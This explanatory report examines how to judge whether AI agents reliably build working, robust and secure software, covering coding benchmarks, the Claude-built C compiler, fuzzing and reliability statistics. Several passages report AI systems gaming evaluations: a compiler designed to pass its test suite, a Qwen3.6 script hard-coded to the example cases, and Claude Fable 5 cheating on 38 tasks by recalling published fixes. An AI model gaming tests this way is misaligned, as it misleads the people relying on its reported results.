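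Other records use the name ProgramBench for different measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench*, a database of results, stores a fractional test score for each attempt. Anyone writing a bet on "90% on ProgramBench" would need to specify whether it means that 180 programs have no known fault or that the average program fails one test in ten.

Counting tests also makes models look more alike. By Anthropic's measure, Fable 5.1 was 1.3 points ahead of Fable 5 and 2.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. Judged by those figures alone, little changed over the summer. The share of programs finished is a better measure of progress towards Marcus's milestone, although the substituted models make the rise from 2% to 7% hard to interpret.

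### Building from a written specification

An agent rebuilding a program can settle any doubt about its behaviour by running the original, but the clinic has only the manager's page. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clinic's situation. In each of its 17 tasks, an agent starts with an empty folder, a document listing the product's requirements, and a contract that fixes the names of the functions and commands the tests will use. The agent has two hours to deliver a complete project.

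The tasks come from real open-source projects, including parsers, a tool for storing large files and a set of navigation filters. A configuration-file parser, for example, must let users choose how it converts decimal numbers. The hidden tests supply an exact converter and check that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1 and that whole numbers bypass the converter. Before releasing a task, the researchers confirmed that a version of the original project passed every test and that deliberately broken versions failed.

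An agent solves a task only if every hidden test passes. Under this rule GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of 17 tasks, the best result among 18 combinations of model and harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14. Each model solved three fewer tasks in its other harness. Each combination ran only once per task, so part of that difference could be chance.

A score of 88% is possible here, when the best ProgramBench score is 19%, partly because the requirements document states the behaviour, so agents don't have to discover it by experiment. The first 11 tasks also come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, and several of the 17 tasks are small libraries. Pei Yang and colleagues expect lower scores on unfamiliar projects.

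Of the 306 runs across all 18 combinations, 134 succeeded. Another 51 never got a complete set of test results, mostly because the agent ran out of time or finished without submitting anything. The remaining 121 failed at least one test, but 95 of these runs passed at least 90% of their tests, 80 passed at least 95% and 23 passed at least 99%. Lowering the standard for success to 95% of tests would have raised the share of successful runs from 44% to 70%. The table shows the effect on the nine highest-scoring combinations.

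| Model and harness | Tasks with every test passed, of 17 | Tasks with at least 95% passed, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in OpenCode | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon in OpenCode | 9 | 15 |
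| Grok 4.7 in Cursor | 8 | 15 |

With a 95% threshold, the first six are practically tied and close to the maximum, and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code moves ahead of the same model in OpenCode. Both columns describe the same 153 attempts, but the right-hand one could be cited as evidence that AI can already build small programs from a specification, and the middle one as a reason to doubt it.

### The arithmetic of passing every test

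On one task, a program that detects patterns in prose, Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 387 of 388 tests and got no credit, because credit requires passing every test. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 388 would be about 68% (0.999^388). With a 99% chance per test, it would be about 2%.

The average test pass rate would differ by less than one point between those two programs, but the number of fully solved tasks would differ by a factor of more than thirty. This is why the share of solved tasks can stay near zero for a long time while a model improves, and then climb quickly.

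Passing every test also gets harder as the number of tests grows. ProgramBench has between 224 and 14,645 tests per program. A builder with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would have an 80% chance of a perfect score on the shortest list, a 46% chance on a list of median length, and less than a one in two million chance on the longest. Two tasks in the same benchmark can therefore require very different levels of correctness, and an evaluator could lower every model's score by writing more tests.

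Real failures are not independent, because different tests rely on the same code. If the clinic's program misreads dates, every test that involves a date may fail. If the program doesn't start, all the tests fail. An agent that overlooks one sentence of a specification will fail all the tests that depend on that sentence, whether there are two or fifty.

As a result, failures tend to cluster, so some programs have many and others have none. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed 14 hidden tests across Zero2Repo, 12 in the navigation filters and two in a parser. If those failures had been spread at random, they would probably have caused about half of the 17 programs to fail at least one test, instead of two. For a given average pass rate, clustering leaves more programs with perfect scores than the formula predicts. The formula therefore shows why near misses are common, but it can't be used to convert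 an average like Anthropic's 87.6% into a number of working programs.

### When one failure counts as failure

The clinic manager has forty test situations, one of which is double booking. A program that fails only that one scores 97.5%, but the manager would be right to reject it. John Yang and colleagues defend requiring every test to pass because a single failure can point to a fundamental flaw. They also warn that the share of tests passed is not a reliable guide to how much of the program works, since it depends on how many tests cover each feature.

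TestSuiteBench planted faults in working programs, one at a time, and tried to make each fault break a single requirement. One fault made hostctl, which manages the list of website names on a computer, keep only the first of three names that a user added. Another meant that Skeema, which manages the structure of databases, could connect through a different port from the one in the server's address and possibly reach the wrong database. Exactly one reference test caught each fault. The benchmark's median program has 679 tests, so a program with a fault like these could pass more than 99.8% of its tests.

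On the other hand, some failures are trivial. The rebuilt gotree failed only one test, of a rarely used command, and few of its users would notice. The test can also be at fault. ProgramBench's tests record what the original program did, including its mistakes, so a rebuilt program that corrected one would fail the test for it. Some of the tests that Egashira and colleagues had to fix by hand required a crash at a particular line of the original's source code, a line that a rebuilt program would not have.

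All-or-nothing scoring also hides what went wrong. On Zero2Repo's navigation filters, which no agent solved, a submission that passed 316 of 320 tests scored zero, as did one that passed 151 and five combinations that did not submit in time. Pei Yang and colleagues publish the reasons for failure beside the scores because an agent that missed a rule needs different improvements from one that never finished.

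The full standard is the right one for judging whether AI has produced a program with no known fault, provided somebody has checked the tests. A partial standard is useful for comparing models but is a poor way to decide whether a particular program works, because it treats all tests as equally important. The manager could improve on both standards by sorting the forty situations by importance before seeing the program. The program might have to prevent double booking and lost appointments every time, while two failures among the other situations would be acceptable.

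### No worse than a person's version

The tests in ProgramBench and Zero2Repo come from programs that people wrote, so human work gets full marks almost by definition. Neither benchmark includes scores for people who attempted the tasks under the same conditions. A skilled programmer who had to rebuild SQLite from its manual and a running copy would probably fail some of the tests too, so a model's score of 19% does not mean it is a fifth as good as a person.

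A fair comparison would give a contractor the same specification as the AI and run the same hidden tests on both programs. If the contractor's program passed 38 of the clinic's 40 tests, the AI's target would also be 38. The judge would have to choose how good the contractor should be and how much time to allow. The judge would also have to weigh the faults by severity, because a program that shows one wrong date is better than one that loses an afternoon's bookings, even though each fails one test.

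This standard could be much easier for AI to meet than the full one. GPT-6 Astra in Codex spent a little over four hours on all 17 of Zero2Repo's projects, and a programmer probably couldn't build 17 such projects in that time, let alone fail fewer than 14 tests. The model had an advantage because the projects were familiar, but a contractor may also have built similar software before. The comparison is harder to guess for larger programs. Fable 5.1 failed about one test in eight in Anthropic's version of ProgramBench, and a professional who delivered a finished product with that failure rate would expect complaints.

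### When the builder also writes the tests

Outside a benchmark, there are usually no hidden tests, so an agent that builds something new has to write its own. The user often sees only a report that these tests all passed. TestSuiteBench measures how reliably such a report shows that the program works.

Egashira and colleagues gave agents detailed specifications of 165 programs, with a median length of about 5,600 words, and told them to write a complete set of tests without seeing the program. The researchers ran those tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program. They counted a fault as caught if at least one test that passed on the correct version failed on the faulty one.

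Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the faults, GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models each caught less than 40%. The agents seem to have understood the specifications, since 96% of Opus 5's tests were correct. The same models wrote programs from those specifications, and the best of these programs passed 93% of the reference tests on average.

The agents' tests fell short mostly because they left out checks. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested with only one. In another case, Opus 5's test requested a script for one command-line shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for a different shell passed. Letting Sol run the correct program while it wrote its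 tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, which suggests that unclear specifications were not the main problem.

The 55.5% is not an estimate of how many ordinary bugs an agent would find, because the benchmark uses faults that few tests could detect. Tests would catch a fault that breaks half the program much more easily. However, the benchmark's specifications make faults easier to catch, because they are far more detailed than most real specifications. On 30 of the programs, Sol caught 25.5% of faults with the benchmark's specification and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

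Pei Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could close the last gap in Zero2Repo themselves, since the specification states the behaviour that the hidden tests check. TestSuiteBench suggests this is optimistic. Suppose a new program contains twenty faults of the kind that Egashira and colleagues planted. Tests as good as Opus 5's would reveal about eleven. The agent could fix those, rerun the tests and truthfully report that everything passed, while about nine faults remained. More might remain if the agent overlooked the same requirements when writing both the program and its tests.

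Tests from Opus 5 caught 54% of the faults, and adding tests from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised that to only 59%. The clinic's manager should therefore put more trust in the forty situations in the drawer than in the 4,000 lines of tests that came with the program.

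## How is robustness tested beyond the cases the builder prepared for?

One person thought of all forty situations in the manager's drawer, and within a month the clinic's patients will do things that neither the manager nor the agent imagined. Robustness is how well a program handles such unforeseen actions.

The usual definition of robustness, from a 1990 software glossary by the engineers' association IEEE, is how far a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions" (quoted in Shahrokni and Feldt, 2013). Functioning correctly usually means rejecting an invalid input. If a patient asks for an appointment on 31 February, the program should report that the date doesn't exist and keep running.

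A strict reading of the definition of robustness excludes some common causes of failure. A program can break on a valid input, such as a patient's surname of O'Brien, or after a routine operating system update, which doesn't count as stress. The table uses a broader definition and gives the usual test for each kind of problem.

| Trouble | Example at the clinic | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | A booking for 31 February | Break each rule in turn and check that the program refuses |
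| Unusual but valid input | The apostrophe in O'Brien, which has a special meaning in database commands | Generate large numbers of valid inputs, including odd ones |
| Changed environment | A new version of the server's operating system | Install the program on clean machines with different systems |
| Heavy load | Five hundred patients logging in at once when the phones fail | Simulate more and more users until the program slows down or stops |
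| Deliberate attack | A patient who changes a number in the web address to see someone else's appointment | Try known methods of attack |

### Inputs that nobody chose

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. For the booking system it could work like this:

1. A generator produces a random sequence of requests to book, move and cancel appointments. Some are invalid, and some arrive at the same moment.
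2. The fuzzer sends them to the program and watches for failures. A crash is easy to spot. A wrong result is harder, because nobody has worked out the right answer to a million random sequences, so the fuzzer checks rules that must always hold, such as that no doctor has two patients in one slot.
3. Suppose a rule breaks after 3,000 requests. A second tool removes some requests, runs the rest again, and keeps the shorter sequence if the failure still occurs. It repeats this until perhaps two requests remain, both for the 10:00 slot.
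4. A programmer fixes the fault, adds the short sequence to the permanent tests and restarts the fuzzer.

Fuzzing could well have found the clinic's double booking before two patients did. It spares the tester from choosing inputs, but somebody still has to define a correct result. For example, the fuzzer wouldn't detect reminders going to the wrong phone unless somebody had written a rule about reminders.

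Compilers are easier to check because several exist for the same language. In differential testing, a fuzzer generates a random program, compiles it with two compilers and runs both versions. If they print different results, and the language's rules allow only one, at least one compiler is wrong. Computer scientist John Regehr's research group built two fuzzers for C compilers. Csmith relies on differential testing, while YARPGen calculates in advance what each generated program should print. In early 2026, people tried both on a compiler written by AI.

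### The C compiler that 16 agents wrote

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents work in parallel to write a C compiler in Rust. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access but had existing compiler test suites to guide them.

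The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video converter FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites, including one designed to be difficult from GCC, the usual C compiler on Linux.

Carlini also lists the compiler's limits. One early stage of starting Linux on a PC needs code of at most 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version exceeded 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler could not compile some projects. With every optimisation on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but mostly failed, partly because fixes kept breaking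 other features.

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program, which prints one line and was the example in the compiler's own instructions. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), one programmer's comparison of the compiler with GCC, reproduces the error message, which reports that a file called stddef.h is missing. "Hello world" includes a standard file, stdio.h, which includes stddef.h. GCC keeps its copy of stddef.h in a folder whose name contains GCC's version number. In *Fix #1*, the programmer figitaki (2026) found that the compiler had a fixed list of these folders, covering GCC versions 10 to 14, but recent versions of Fedora and Ubuntu came with GCC 15 or later. figitaki proposed adding versions 15 and 16, and other users replied that their systems named the folder differently or that the compiler still failed.

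Users joked that the compiler could build Linux but not "hello world". Both results are possible because the Linux kernel includes its own versions of these header files and doesn't use stdio.h, so building it never tests whether a compiler can find the system's copy. SQLite does use stdio.h. It presumably compiled for Carlini because the agents worked in containers, which are copies of one prepared system, and that system had a version of GCC on the list. The fault was in how the compiler handled a changed environment, so compiling more C programs in the same container would not have revealed it.

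### Lattner's prediction

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler real progress and a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner also thought that several design choices were made to pass tests. The most serious was that the compiler hard-coded what its tests needed instead of parsing the system's header files, such as stdio.h. Lattner concluded from this that the compiler would not "generalize well beyond its test-suite".

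The complaint about headers seems a little too broad, since the compiler was reading line 34 of the system's stdio.h when the "hello world" error occurred. But a fixed list of five GCC versions is a good example of what Lattner meant.

Fuzzing tested the prediction. A user had already reported that the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it. One of the shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by three and prints the answer. Several bugs involved mixing up numbers that can be negative with numbers that cannot. In one, the compiler treated many values as no larger than 2,147,483,647 when they could be almost twice that, and used a method of division that fails for the larger ones.

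After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight and found no wrong code in about 200,000 programs. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which had not been used to choose the fixes, and found no failures in another 200,000 programs.

Lattner was right about the compiler as released. A failure rate of 14% on valid programs is terrible, even if random programs contain far more strange arithmetic than ordinary ones. However, 11 small repairs were enough for the compiler to handle everything the two fuzzers could generate. If its design couldn't handle C beyond the original tests, as Regehr had thought quite possible, the bugs should have kept coming. An expert ran this process and once had to throw away Codex's work on a faulty test case, so the result doesn't show that agents would have made the compiler robust on their own.

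The fuzzers generate only valid programs, so they don't test how the compiler handles invalid ones. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a commentary on every sentence of the C standard, tested both kinds in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). He found that the compiler handled awkward scoping rules and rarely used features such as complex numbers, but accepted many programs that break the language's rules, for example by declaring two variables with the same name in the same scope. Jones suspects that the cause is the training data, because published C code has nearly always been compiled already and rarely contains such errors. Linux and SQLite don't contain them either, but programmers writing new code make them every day and expect the compiler to report them.

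Another weakness appeared under load. *CCC vs GCC* reports that SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler, but a set of database operations that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC took two hours and six minutes. Inserting 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long, but one query that compared those rows with 10,000 others took more than two hours instead of a twentieth of a second. Anyone who had tried the database on a small table would have thought it slightly slow. The clinic could miss a similar slowdown if its forty situations involve twenty patients and its records contain 20,000.

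### What Linux says about the next program

Linux is a demanding test of how much of the C language a compiler can process. The configuration used in *CCC vs GCC* has 2,844 C files, many of which depend on GCC's own extensions to the language. A compiler that accepts them all can process most of what ordinary C programs contain, and passing a test suite alone would be weaker evidence of that.

The agents worked on the compiler until it could build Linux, with GCC available for comparison, so their success shows that they could make it work for that program. To estimate how often a new program will compile and run correctly, someone would have to pick a sample of programs that the agents had never worked on, try each one once and count the failures. Carlini's remark that the compiler builds many projects but not all is the nearest thing to such an estimate, and it doesn't include a failure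 rate.

Even Linux did not build for everyone. In *CCC vs GCC*, all 2,844 files compiled without an error, but linking them into a kernel failed with 40,784 undefined references. The programmer traced these to malformed entries that the compiler had produced for two of the kernel's tables. Carlini had built a kernel that started, and it is unclear which difference between the two set-ups caused the failure. A successful start also does not show that the compiler translated all of the code correctly, because starting a computer runs only part of the kernel. For example, the kernel would still start if the compiler had silently mistranslated the driver for a printer that was not connected.

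In the project's README, *Claude's C Compiler*, the human author sensibly advises people not to use the code, because nobody has validated it. In February 2026, someone with a new C program could reasonably have expected the compiler to accept it if the compiler could find the header files, but would have been unwise to trust the output without comparing it with GCC's.

### From demonstration to delivery

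The compiler is a single project with an exact specification. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents demonstrate with what they deliver across 25 tasks. In each task, the coding agent had to build another AI agent, a program that calls a language model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database.

In ten of the tasks, the builder started with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit its program up to ten times and get a score and comments on the examples. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six cases the builder had not seen. These cases tested only what was in the requirement, but deliberately included parts of it that the examples did not cover. Runs that crashed, ran out of time or delivered nothing usable got zero automatically, and a language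 model marked the rest out of 100.

Five models attempted each of the ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. In 11 runs, the program scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development. Those 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 over all ten tasks. On ten further tasks, which involved adding features to existing agents, the best average was 31.6.

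Qwen3.6, a small open model, produced the plainest example. The database analyst it built was a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for them. The script averaged 96 at the end of development. On the unseen requests, it stopped five times with the message "Unknown case type" and once because a table did not exist.

Most failures were easy to see when the program was run on a new case, but much harder to see in the code. Of the recorded runs on unseen cases, 58% crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to produce a valid result. When a language model reviewed the source without running it, programs that went on to score zero got an average of 44.2 and the others 45.8, excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures. Jiahao Wang and colleagues also told some builders to invent varied cases and test on them. The average score for a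 paper translator rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts, and the average for a slide generator barely changed.

A drop from 90 to 10 is far too large to assume for all AI-built software. An agent that contains a language model is harder to get right than a parser, and a program can fail the unseen cases either because it handles new inputs badly or because it lacks a feature altogether. The main comparison also left out the strongest models of the time, and newer models working to an exact contract did far better on Zero2Repo's hidden tests. AgentSWE does establish that a high score on cases the builder could practise on may mean almost nothing. The example on the clinic manager's page is one of those cases, even if the agent books it perfectly.

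### Does a program work if it isn't secure?

Attackers look for inputs the builder overlooked, so good average behaviour is weak evidence that software is secure. Some benchmarks now run separate tests for function and security on the same code.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark, described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a security hole that somebody later repaired. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that covered only what it should do. They then ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the repair, having checked that the security tests would accept any secure solution.

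Claude 4 Sonnet's code worked on 57.0% of the tasks, and it was both working and secure on 11.8%. One of its failures was a password check for the web framework Django. The check always gave the right answer, so it passed the functional tests. But it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, while the secure version does extra work to keep the response time constant. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

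Newer models still produce working code more often than code that is also secure. Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 for Endor Labs on 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The model's code worked on 59.8% of the tasks and was both working and secure on 19.0%. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. Compagna also found that the model had cheated on 38 tasks, mostly by recalling the published fix, so the figures may overstate the model's ability.

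Programs written from scratch seem to lose less. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application, and it attacks the result with exploits that experts designed. *SecureVibe* (Danqing Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen 3.5 on AutoBaxBench, which is related to BaxBench, and on PatchEval-Gen, which was built in the same way as SusVibes.

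| Tasks | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes: features in existing code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes: features in existing code | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% |
| Endor Labs: changes to existing code | Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% |
| PatchEval-Gen: features in existing code | Qwen 3.5 | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| AutoBaxBench: new web applications | Qwen 3.5 | 33.7% | 18.5% |

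About half of Qwen's working web applications were secure, compared with less than a quarter of the working features it added to existing code. The tasks in existing code came from places where a person had already made a mistake, which probably explains part of the difference.

Training an agent to write secure code helps more than reminding it about security. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which category of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked. Danqing Wang and colleagues found that Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more secure code, to plan and test for risks that the request didn't mention. They trained Qwen on examples of such planning and testing, then rewarded it for code that passed functional and security tests. On new web applications, the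 share of its solutions that were secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%, and it also wrote more programs that worked.

Security should count as part of "working" whenever a program keeps other people's data or accepts input from strangers, which includes nearly everything on the web. Most of these weaknesses would hardly matter in a game on one person's laptop. The clinic manager's page doesn't mention attackers, so a program that lets one patient read another's appointments arguably meets its specification. It still shouldn't count as working, because a competent contractor would protect medical information without being told. On the SusVibes figures, a judge who ignored security would accept about five programs for every one that was also secure.

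### Human software breaks too

Compilers written by people have had almost all the failures described in this section. Sangal (2009), in *Hello world not compiling*, reported the same missing stddef.h with a version of GCC. A Clang user who had the same problem was told in *stddef.h missing* that their set-up was probably broken. lemon (2026), who is writing another C compiler, describes the system's header files as the first obstacle for any new compiler. In a stress test in *Evaluating Claude C compiler* (2026), a program that called itself ten million levels deep crashed when built with either Claude's compiler or unoptimised GCC.

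Mature compilers have also had many bugs. Csmith and YARPGen have each found many hundreds of them. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer describes having AI write a fuzzer for a low-level language used on Nvidia's chips, then leaving it to find bugs overnight without having read any of the code.

Regehr says, though, that the bugs found in established compilers are mostly in the optimiser, where the code is extremely intricate, while the 11 in Claude's compiler are what one would expect from somebody who hadn't read the C standard carefully. Regehr doesn't recall finding any like them in GCC, but perhaps found one or two in Clang when it was very young.

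GCC is an unfair comparison because thousands of people have worked on it since 1987. A fairer one would be a compiler that a person or small team had written for about what Claude's cost. Regehr doubts that many programmers could write one as capable as Claude's in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a tool for reading C and was still fixing bugs a year later. It would be easy to run the same 202 random programs through a compiler that a person had spent six months writing, but nobody seems to have done so.

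SusVibes can't provide a human comparison for Claude 4 Sonnet's security score of 11.8% either. In every task, a programmer originally wrote insecure code and someone later repaired it, so the original programmers would score 0% for security and the people who made the repairs would score 100%. Both scores result from how the researchers chose the tasks.

A fair test would use features chosen without regard to whether anyone had got them wrong before. The request to contractors and agents alike would not mention security, and the hidden tests would include odd inputs, unfamiliar machines and attacks. The judge would also have to decide when to compare the results, because an agent's software might be less robust than a careful contractor's at delivery but more robust after a month of bug reports. Established software is robust largely because users have reported faults in it for years, and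 Regehr's 11 repairs suggest that AI-written software can improve in the same way.

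## What does "reliably" mean, and how many trials does it take to show it?

Marcus asked for AI that can "reliably construct" programs, so his criterion is builder reliability, meaning how often an AI system delivers a working program when someone repeats a request or makes another of the same kind. People who distrust AI-written software are often worried instead about product reliability, which is how rarely a finished program fails in use.

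An agent can be more or less reliable than the programs it builds. Suppose one agent builds five booking systems, of which four don't work and the fifth runs for three years without a fault. Another agent gives every clinic a usable system, but each one double-books a patient about once a month. Claude's C compiler, after Regehr's 11 repairs, translated about 400,000 random programs without a detected error. This is good evidence about one product on one kind of input, but it is almost no evidence of how often a team of agents would produce another compiler as good.

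### Failure rates and the mix of inputs

Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program fails on a share p of its inputs and receives K inputs an hour, its failure rate is Kp per hour and the mean time between failures is 1/(Kp) hours. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

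The clinic's program handled perhaps 200 requests a day and double-booked one slot in its first ten working days. That single failure gives a crude estimate of one failure per 2,000 requests, or one every ten working days. If another clinic released a whole month's appointments at eight o'clock on a Monday, and hundreds of patients pressed "confirm" together, the same program could fail several times in a minute.

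Engineers call the mix of inputs that a program receives in real use its operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a failure rate applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that test results predict it only if the tests resemble real use. For example, the error rates the two fuzzers found in Claude's compiler don't show how often it would fail on the C code that people write.

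### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some software has to be extremely reliable. In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system that may fail in no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its mean time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

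Fixing bugs during testing doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its bugs. If that improvement continued at the same pace, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

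Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. Three weeks without a failure at the clinic would give even odds of three more, but a billion failure-free hours would be needed for the same odds of surviving a billion more. Strong prior confidence in the program would shorten the wait, but that confidence would also need evidence.

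They also show that the returns from testing diminish quickly. For one command and control system, the mean time to failure was only 3.7 times as long after nearly 12 times as much testing. Testing exposes the common faults early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for a long time. If a criterion required AI to demonstrate aircraft-grade reliability by testing before release, no human team could meet it either.

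The clinic needs far less, and a system that gets few requests is much easier to test. At 200 requests a day, it handles about 50,000 in a working year. If the program can process a request in a tenth of a second, a tester can simulate that year in under an hour and a half. The test has to include patients who press "confirm" at the same time, and it has to check every result.

### At least one success, or all of them

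Two measures of builder reliability have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt works independently with the same probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent builds a working booking system 90% of the time and eight clinics each ask for one, the chance that at least one clinic gets a working system is 99.999999%, but the chance that all eight do is only 43%. For an agent that succeeds half the time, those chances are 99.6% and 0.4%.

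*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time. Pass@k was already common in code generation, where good tests can identify the attempt that worked.

Real agents are more likely to solve some tasks than others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three open models in 12 set-ups on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, ten times each. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, its pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and its pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, an agent that solved a task in eight of ten runs has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 47%. The table gives averages over all 500 tasks.

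| Model and harness | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved 99% of them at least once in five attempts and only 10% of them all five times. The real figures are much closer together because it solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Raising an average success rate to the power k therefore doesn't give pass^k. The models in the experiment were well behind the best models of December 2026, which may have a smaller gap between the two figures.

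Scores on a whole benchmark also varied between runs, with the best and worst of ten runs of the same set-up differing by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained even when the model always chose its most likely next token. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and a small early difference then led to a different solution. Zero2Repo's scores come from a single run of each of only 17 tasks, so they must be affected by chance at least as much.

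A published demonstration is often closer to pass@k than to pass^k. Someone who asks five times and posts the best program has shown that at least one of five attempts worked. The same selection happens when many people each try once, even if everyone is honest. If a thousand people ask an agent for a game and one in twenty gets a good one, fifty impressive videos appear and nobody posts the other 950 results. Viewers of any one video can't tell how large k was. Even Epoch AI's careful report on gotree gives the result of the best versions. To support a claim about the builder, a demonstration must include the number of attempts, counting the abandoned ones.

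### Twenty successes in twenty

An agent that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of building 20 working programs in a row (0.9^20), so 20 successes in 20 trials don't show that an agent is almost perfectly reliable.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is close to 3/n for small p because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 trials, the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 13.9%, so 20 successes support a success rate of about 86% or more. With one failure in 20 trials, that lower bound drops to 78%.

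| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

These numbers make high reliability expensive to show for large programs. Rebuilding gotree cost $251, so 299 attempts would cost about $75,000. Each C compiler cost nearly $20,000, so 299 would cost about $6 million. Requiring more trials in a criterion therefore raises the cost of judging it. That cost is probably one reason why the most impressive demonstrations are single cases.

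The lower bound is more cautious than a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, somebody who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 95% after 20 successes. A clinic deciding whether to try the agent can reasonably use that estimate, but somebody who claims to have shown reliability should use the lower bound, 86%.

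Both calculations assume that the trials resemble the cases in the claim. Twenty booking systems for similar clinics are weak evidence about payroll software, and twenty attempts at one request measure reliability only on that request. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, makes 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. That is enough for a precise average over the whole set, but even a perfect record on one task supports a claim of only 86% reliability on that task. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes exactly the required changes, and a crash of the test system counts as a failure.

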